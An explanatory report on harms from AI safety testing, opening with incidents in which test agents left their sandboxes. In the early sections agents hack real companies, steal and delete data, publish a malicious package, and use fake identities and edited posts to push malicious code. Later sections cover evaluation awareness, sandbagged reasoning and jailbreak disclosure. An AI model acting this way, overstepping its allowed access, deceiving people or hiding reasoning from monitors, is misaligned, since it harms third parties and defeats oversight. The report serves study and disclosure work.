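Three of the four incidents were single runs, and the other comprised four runs with the same target:

- **Claude Opus 4.6, January:** An early version of the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less than the others, but does not think it was more severe.
- **Claude Opus 4.7:** The fictional target shared its name with a real company. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional one, it attacked the real one, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
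- **Claude Mythos 5:** The model published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
- **An internal research model:** The model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

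In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 incident had done the most serious damage. Its later assessment adds that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. However, Anthropic is more worried by Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5 did not know the security company existed, but it had released an attack that could hit anyone who installed the package. It did so even though it had reasoned early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It had also gone to great lengths to publish the package, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an account.

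Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but nobody was watching them live. The public registry's security system removed the malicious package without Anthropic learning of it. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, which staff found only in August, about seven months after it happened.

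### The UK AI Security Institute's three days

AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. The agents therefore did not break through a barrier or find an accidental opening. By AISI's count, they took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

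Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project, from which it could have spread to other people's software. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

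The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code inside. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects on real systems. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

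This behaviour went on for three days before AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. AISI then responded much faster than the two companies had. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The dates suggest that the warning from the earlier cases had not spread widely. OpenAI had announced its incident four days before AISI's agents first overstepped. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in its own tests, and it had stopped those tests. From 25 July, AISI was running the same model with its filters off and open internet access. Neither Anthropic nor AISI mentions a warning in its report.

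| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ExploitGym hacking tasks | Capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular | Challenge on two simulated networks |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Main model | Unreleased research model | Four different Claude models | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the board, 700 in the attack | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
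| Known harm | Break-in at Hugging Face, misuse of two other parties' accounts or systems | Break-ins at several organisations, stolen and deleted data | No lasting harm found |
| How testers found out | Alert about OpenAI's own network | Review prompted by OpenAI's case | Alert about unusual traffic |
| Time from first attack to discovery | 8 days | Up to 7 months | 3 days |

### Shared causes

In all three cases, agents were working on tasks they could not solve, or believed they could not. OpenAI's figures are the strongest evidence because they compare hundreds of tasks within one test. Anthropic's research model had lost contact with its target, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could not abandon its task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI has pointed out that impossible tasks do not explain every attack. They also do not make an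 attack inevitable, since most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, although many had hard tasks.

Unclear limits help explain only two of the cases. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems the models could attack, and clearer wording might have stopped Opus 4.7. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction. OpenAI's agents, however, understood that they were out of bounds. Their instructions restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its target, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while working out how to get round it. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems.

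No one was monitoring the agents' behaviour live in any of the three tests. OpenAI and AISI discovered the problem through general security tools, which detect odd traffic or logins but not whether an agent is still doing its task. Anthropic had to search old transcripts. It later tested its new monitors on those transcripts, and the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries the company most.

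Each organisation also relied too heavily on one protection. OpenAI trusted its network restrictions, and when agents got past them in May and June, it fixed the known holes and restarted. Anthropic trusted that the exercises were offline and did not check every connection. AISI had isolated its own systems well, and no agent tried to break into them, but it relied on the models' good behaviour to keep everyone else safe. In each case, once that protection failed, little could stop an agent except the defences of the people it attacked.

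Agents at OpenAI and AISI could also build on other agents' work. AISI's later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left, and OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on the message board. Anthropic found no sign of this in its own incidents, where each model worked alone. This sharing may be one reason the attack on Hugging Face went so much further, although OpenAI was also running far more agents.

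### Models or test set-up?

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In its public account, the company calls it a "warning shot" for the world. Both descriptions could be right, since other developers also build persistent agents that work in groups and do not always notice when a task is impossible.

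OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident suggest that the set-up mattered a great deal. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that the research model had learned some of the relevant habits in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, as did the more serious forms of unauthorised communication.

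Anthropic changed its explanation the most. In July it blamed an operational failure, but its later assessment also cited faults in the models. Irregular, the contractor, has emphasised the difficulty of the work. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it called for more carefully controlled test environments and argued that the discoveries show "the need for rigorous testing".

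AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Its results also give some reason to blame the model, because seven models had the same open internet access and lack of filters, yet Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the trouble. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into the open-source project. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, the model still attacked after receiving information that its target was a real person. In OpenAI's case, the research model made up 95% of the attackers, but we cannot tell whether it was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

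How much blame a model deserves also depends on whether it knew its targets were real. Anthropic had told its models that everything was simulated, so they had some excuse. That excuse was weak for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and carried on. AISI's first report gave a mixed picture of what the agents understood. OpenAI's agents had the least excuse. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

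## What harm can testing do when nothing leaves the test environment?

A test can do harm even if no agent reaches a computer outside the test environment. Its transcripts may end up in the training data of later models, and a developer acting on its results may accidentally hide a fault. Someone may steal the dangerous model used in the test, or the work may harm the testers.

### Tests in the training data

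Tests that researchers publish on the web can end up in the training data of later models. In 2025, Anthropic noticed an early version of Claude Opus 4 referring to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company. The name came from an experiment in which researchers had told a model that Jones Foods was involved in its training and wanted it to play down animal welfare. About 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment had entered Opus 4's training data without the instructions that set up the fiction, and the model had learned to invent the missing instructions. When a tester used the experiment's format to ask how it was, the model reasoned that it had to put Jones Foods first.

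Anthropic mostly removed the habit by training the model to answer the experiment's prompts like an older Claude model that the transcripts had not influenced. After some small experiments, the company thinks the transcripts are very unlikely to have changed the model's behaviour more broadly. The lasting harm is that Anthropic can no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment when it assesses Opus 4.

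The company now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which are machine-readable markers that help developers keep the files out of training data. A news story or forum post that retells the test without the marker can still end up in that data. Researchers can also experiment on models that finished their main training before a test was published, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching Claude Why*, but this approach does not help a developer who has to assess a new model.

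### Stories about misbehaving AI

A broader worry is that published safety tests add to the text from which models may learn to misbehave. A model trained on many stories and research papers in which AI assistants lie or resist being shut down may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act on that prediction. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

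*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled study of the idea. The researchers trained four versions of a small model that differed only in their training data about AI. For two of the versions, they generated millions of documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a dilemma. The AI chooses well in one set and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of one version's training data. The researchers then asked each version what it would do in thousands of situations, each with a good and a bad option. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

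| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had little effect. They raised the rate of bad choices by six points on questions they closely matched, with thousands of documents per question, and made no difference on the others. Removing ordinary discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed 9.3% of the main training text, including both science fiction and safety research. The experiment therefore cannot show how much harm published tests do.

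The researchers then gave all four versions the same follow-up training, which included safety examples. Surprisingly, the version trained on the extra bad stories afterwards made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. But the harm persisted when they added the bad stories only near the end of the main training.

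In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the study on a much more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy on 230,000 of the bad documents, another on 230,000 of the good ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through maths and programming problems, without any safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests in which the model worked as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly. In some chat tests, both copies trained on the extra documents behaved better than the one trained on neither set.

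OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly, may have made the subject more prominent to the model. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but raises the possibility that examples of misbehaviour help a model learn good behaviour faster in later training. The extra documents may also have made the copies better at spotting tests, which OpenAI did not check.

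The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than web text. It gives the example of Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it learned to be rather than like the Terminator. But Claude 4 models also chose blackmail in some of Anthropic's fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had read, most likely in science fiction, because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not cover work as an agent. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

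These two accounts are consistent if web text matters mainly in situations that later training doesn't cover. Anthropic cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on stories of admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's description of how Claude should behave. None of this is good evidence that published safety tests have made a leading model behave worse, though Tice and colleagues' experiment with adding stories of AIs behaving badly late in training is a reason to keep checking.

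### Learning to recognise tests

Test material could also make models better at telling when they are being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents to make them associate a particular style of Python code with being tested. They then used the appearance of that style as a sign of evaluation awareness.

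However, most of the awareness seems to come from elsewhere. The study *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* used released versions of an open model saved throughout its training. At the end of pretraining, the long first stage on web text, only about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after training on sample answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Of the sample answers to a set of safety prompts, 21% mentioned a possible test. The rate fell in the next stage, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning, when the model practised on problems with checkable answers.

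OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports a similar rise in o3. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that contained no alignment exercises. Keeping tests off the web would therefore not stop models from recognising them. A model can pick up suspicion from an earlier model's answers, or become more suspicious as it learns to work out what earns a high score. OLMo's figures may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are quite different, but o3 was a leading model in its time.

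### Training against a known failure

A developer who finds a fault will usually try to train it away, but the training may only stop the fault from showing in the test, as with the repairs for emergent misalignment.

Anthropic ran into this when it tried to stop Claude from choosing blackmail and similar acts. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

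Those low rates overstated the improvement, because the training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios before release, almost never chose blackmail in the test. In situations unlike the training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. When this happens, the developer has lost a test that used to detect the fault.

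Anthropic now prefers training material that looks nothing like the test. In its best training set, users face ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them, whereas in the test Claude faces the dilemma itself and can act. Because the two differ, a better score is more likely to reflect a broader change. This set reduced misconduct as much as test-like scenarios that used 28 times as much text, and the model trained on it also did better in the wider audits. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular trick for getting round a model's refusals.

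By this reasoning, the recreated incidents Anthropic added to its pre-release checks will stay useful only if the company does not train models on them or on close copies of them.

The problem is harder when the fault is in what a model writes about tests. On a test where o3 could falsify records, the share of runs in which it reasoned about how it was being graded or watched fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the rest of its training, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its bad ones. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

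A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it can't detect the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to mention tests less in its reasoning. It could still identify tests from the prompt nearly as well as the original model could. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees no clear fix that avoids the risk of making test awareness less visible instead of less common, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a page summarising his talk.

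Developers have responded mainly with restraint. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, which preserves that reasoning as evidence. OpenAI is checking new detection methods against what models write about grading and oversight, while models still write about them. The danger may also vary between models. A study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in the model organism paper, found that adding or removing written suspicion had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In o3, the same kind of edit changed how often the model acted covertly.

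### Theft and misuse of test models

Some tests need a model that would be dangerous if misused, such as a version without safeguards. The developer often has to give outside testers access to it, and every additional account gives attackers another way to reach the model. For instance, the Claude models that attacked real companies during exercises built by Irregular were running without hacking safeguards in what Anthropic calls a third-party evaluation environment.

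In April 2026, people used a contractor's access to get into Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could test and secure their own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), following a report by Bloomberg, says that a small online group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Fortune (2026) describes the group as a handful of users in a private Discord chat. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials along with information from a data breach at another company.

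The group kept using the model regularly and showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. It reportedly did not use the model for hacking tasks, to avoid detection. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. An unnamed source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but neither SiliconANGLE nor Fortune reports any further evidence for this.

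No known attack resulted, but the main protection, a list of approved users, failed on the first day. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack".

This was unauthorised use, not theft of the model itself. A developer can close an account, but it can't get back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once someone has copied them. The thief can also remove any remaining refusals.

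A second case, in October, also involved a supplier but was not a test. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), outside researchers were running the agent, and Anthropic said its source code and model weights were not affected. The intrusion is better evidence of how hard it is to secure suppliers than of how secure the weights are.

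How much a thief gains depends on what anyone can already download. Tice and colleagues published all their models, including the one trained on bad stories, and pointed out that there are simpler ways to make a model misbehave. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen bad behaviour it already has. The researchers also judge the added risk from their finding to be modest, because an attacker would first have to produce that behaviour by training the model on bad data.

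Those arguments are persuasive for small models that lag years behind the best, but much weaker for an unfiltered version of a leading model, because criminals cannot download anything as capable. The risk that such a model will be stolen is a real drawback of the test, even if the test itself goes perfectly.

### Harm to the testers

Unlike most hacking tests, tests for sexual abuse, violent extremism or encouragement of suicide involve disturbing material. The people who run them have to imagine the worst requests and then read the answers. Majumdar and colleagues note that this work can cause psychological harm and make testers less productive.

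There is little direct evidence on how often red-teaming causes psychological harm to the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found hardly any empirical research on the work's psychological effects. One study it cites found that red-teamers, content moderators and data labellers face similar difficulties.

Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from online platforms, are the closest comparison to AI testers. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators have relied on this criterion in lawsuits against their employers. Many large platforms were slow to act, but most now offer mental health support and limit how much of the worst material their moderators see.

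Red-teamers may need more support than content moderators, because their work could be harder. Moderators review material that someone else has made, while red-teamers play the person who wants it and get the model to produce it. Good testing also draws on the tester's own experience and identity, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025). That can mean asking people to look for the kind of abuse they have received themselves.

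The same paper therefore looks for protections in several other occupations. Actors also play malicious characters, therapists have to come to terms with their part in possible harm to others, conflict photographers document terrible things, and moderators review such material repeatedly. The researchers argue that employers have an ethical duty to protect testers rather than leave them to cope alone. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams testing for psychological and social harms limit testers' exposure and provide recovery services. There is so little research on red-teamers that it is unclear how well any of these protections work for them.

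Automated attackers and judges can reduce people's exposure to disturbing replies but not end it, because people still have to check the judges' verdicts. If a team sends reviewers only the most serious or disputed cases, they will read fewer replies, but a larger share will be disturbing.

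## When should findings be published, and who may test?

A tester who finds a failure has to decide whom to tell. A published report helps the developer fix the failure and lets other developers check their own models for it, but attackers can read it too. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it.

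Bostrom distinguished several kinds of hazard, three of which apply to test results. The exact wording that gets past a model's filter is a data hazard. A general description of the weakness is an idea hazard, because a skilled reader may be able to work out the wording from it. Even an announcement that someone has beaten the filter can be an attention hazard, because it draws attackers' attention to the filter. Cutting the details from a report therefore reduces the hazard but may not remove it.

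Many findings, such as a vending-machine agent reporting a $2 fee to the FBI, are almost harmless to publish. The difficult cases are mostly jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and the dangerous answers that jailbroken models give.

### What makes publication more or less risky

If the developer can fix a flaw quickly, a short period of secrecy protects users, and publishing the flaw afterwards does little harm. If nobody knows how to fix it, waiting may only stop people from choosing a safer product. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats the two situations differently. When Transluce finds a security vulnerability that has a feasible fix and could soon help attackers, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It handles behavioural flaws such as flattery or deception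 case by case.

Developers disagree about which group jailbreaks belong to. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have found jailbreaks in leading models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

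Publishing a flaw is also more dangerous if it affects other companies' models. Yuan and colleagues developed their attacks on small open-weight models, then reported a 100% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two DeepSeek models. If a tester warns only one company and publishes once that company has a fix, attackers get a method that still works on other companies' models.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Delaying publication until there is a fix therefore offers little protection, and Transluce may withhold the most dangerous details indefinitely.

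Secrecy is also less useful if someone else will soon find the same flaw. Suppose others have a 5% chance of finding it each month. The chance that it is still secret after three months is 0.95³, or 86%. If better AI tools raise the monthly chance of discovery to 30%, the chance that the flaw is still secret is 70% after one month and 34% after three.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the 90 days that the company used to give software makers to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because Anthropic increasingly sees different finders discover the same bug. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a case from autumn 2026 in which the security company Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming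 language that many websites run on. This evidence concerns ordinary software, but jailbreaks may not stay secret for long either, since many people search for them.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when nobody has agreed how serious a finding is. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers found a way past some of its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. It complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

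Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested the finding, several less capable models identified the same software vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. By that measure, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though the government did lift the controls on 30 June. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

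Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks. An early draft from Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
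- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been severe. It would score 0 now because every security scanner detects the flaw. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

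A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about. But the four measures omit how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which matters a great deal when deciding whom to warn.

### Four ways to publish

| Choice | Who gets the details | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | Anyone can check the finding | Attackers can use it immediately |
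| Delayed release | The developer, then everyone | The developer has time for a fix | Someone else may find the flaw first |
| Trusted parties | Chosen companies, governments or researchers | Several defenders can prepare at once | Details may leak, and outsiders cannot check them |
| Summary only | The tester and usually the developer | Attackers learn little | The public has to take the finding on trust |

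Testers often combine these. After its models attacked real organisations, Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into, and said it would try to release them later.

The choice of transcript was sensible. Attackers had little to learn from it, because the public registry had already removed the package and the model had used only basic hacking techniques. Researchers had more to gain, because this was the incident that worried Anthropic most. For the other incidents, however, researchers cannot check Anthropic's account against a published transcript and have to rely on METR's private review.

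In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners first shared details with trusted parties. PHP's maintainers led the repairs while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections, and the group disclosed the flaws only after that. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for such cases, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

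AI companies could share jailbreaks with one another in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Competition law may be one obstacle to sharing. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop it from deterring companies from working together on security risks.

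Findings about biological and chemical weapons usually reach the public only in summary, if at all. The strongest proof that a jailbreak works is the dangerous answer itself, which testers cannot responsibly publish. Transluce may therefore give a developer details that it leaves out of its public report.

Redaction helps only if somebody acts on the private version. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

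Anthropic and OpenAI have private channels for reporting biology jailbreaks, but the public learns little from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing statistics on how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. This would let outsiders compare developers without helping anyone build a weapon.

Testers may also hold back part of a finding to keep their test useful. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack prompts so it can later check whether the developer fixed the general weakness or only trained the model on the published examples.

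### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure has been standard practice in computer security for decades. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the software's maker a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has helped with this since 1988. It passes reports to every affected company, arranges the period of secrecy and publishes advisories once fixes are ready.

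Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software shows how this works. Under the timetable that starts in January 2027:

1. Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, with a suggested fix where possible.
2. If the maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. It publishes after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or after seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.
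4. Once a fix is available, it normally waits another 30 days before sharing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Anthropic can agree to a longer timetable when a flaw is unusually hard to fix, such as one in critical infrastructure. It may also publish the technical details sooner if they are already public or would help defenders stop attacks. The deadline prevents a company from keeping a finding secret forever. But it also puts pressure on volunteer maintainers, some of whom may struggle to fix a flaw within a month, even if an AI model found it in minutes.

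OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws the company finds in third-party software. Neither policy applies when an outsider finds a flaw in Claude or GPT.

Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center as the system's most ambitious element. It would be a public clearinghouse for known AI flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. It would be especially useful for flaws that affect several models, since testers would no longer have to contact each developer.

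Part of this system now exists in an early form. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) present FLARE-AI, a website that prepares one report for all affected developers, security bodies and incident databases. They estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires only six answers. When it launched in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

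### Which developers accept reports

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of the vendors it examined specified which AI problems people could report. Another 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them.

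By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could find only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete way for people to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) had recorded similar limits at Google and Meta the previous summer.

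Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers one kind of harm in one model. Anthropic set it up after the dispute with the government, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the company is more open about hacking than biology.

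Another reason for the difference may be that a hacking jailbreak often loses its value once the developer blocks it and software makers repair the flaws it exposed, while nobody can repair human biology in the same way. That justifies keeping the dangerous answers from a biology jailbreak secret, and perhaps the jailbreak itself if it works on other models, but not the fact that someone found it.

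### Legal protection for independent testers

Independent testers often break a company's rules just by doing their work. Terms of service commonly forbid users from making a model produce harmful content, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

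Researchers also fear being sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections. It is unclear how far either law applies to attacks on an AI model. But OpenAI argued that the *New York Times* had hacked its model to gather evidence when it tried to get a copyright case dismissed.

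Longpre and colleagues write that this uncertainty leads researchers to choose less sensitive subjects and share results only with people they know. Many prefer open-weight models such as Llama, which they can test on their own computers without risking an account. These observations come from informal conversations among researchers who went ahead, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

The 2024 paper proposed that developers make two promises, together called a safe harbour. Under the legal promise, a developer will not sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under the technical promise, it will try not to suspend researchers' accounts and will offer a transparent appeal if it does. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop if they come across someone else's data. They must also keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed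 period, usually 90 days.

One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. This works well for the legal promise but less well for the technical one, because a company must decide whether to block a suspicious account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

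They also insist that a company must not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Deliberately generating some kinds of content is illegal in some places, even as a test. Companies cannot protect testers from criminal law, so governments would have to.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though its scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, offered a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that it covers only systems the adopting company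 owns or controls. Johnson's (2026) *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no leading AI developer that had adopted it.

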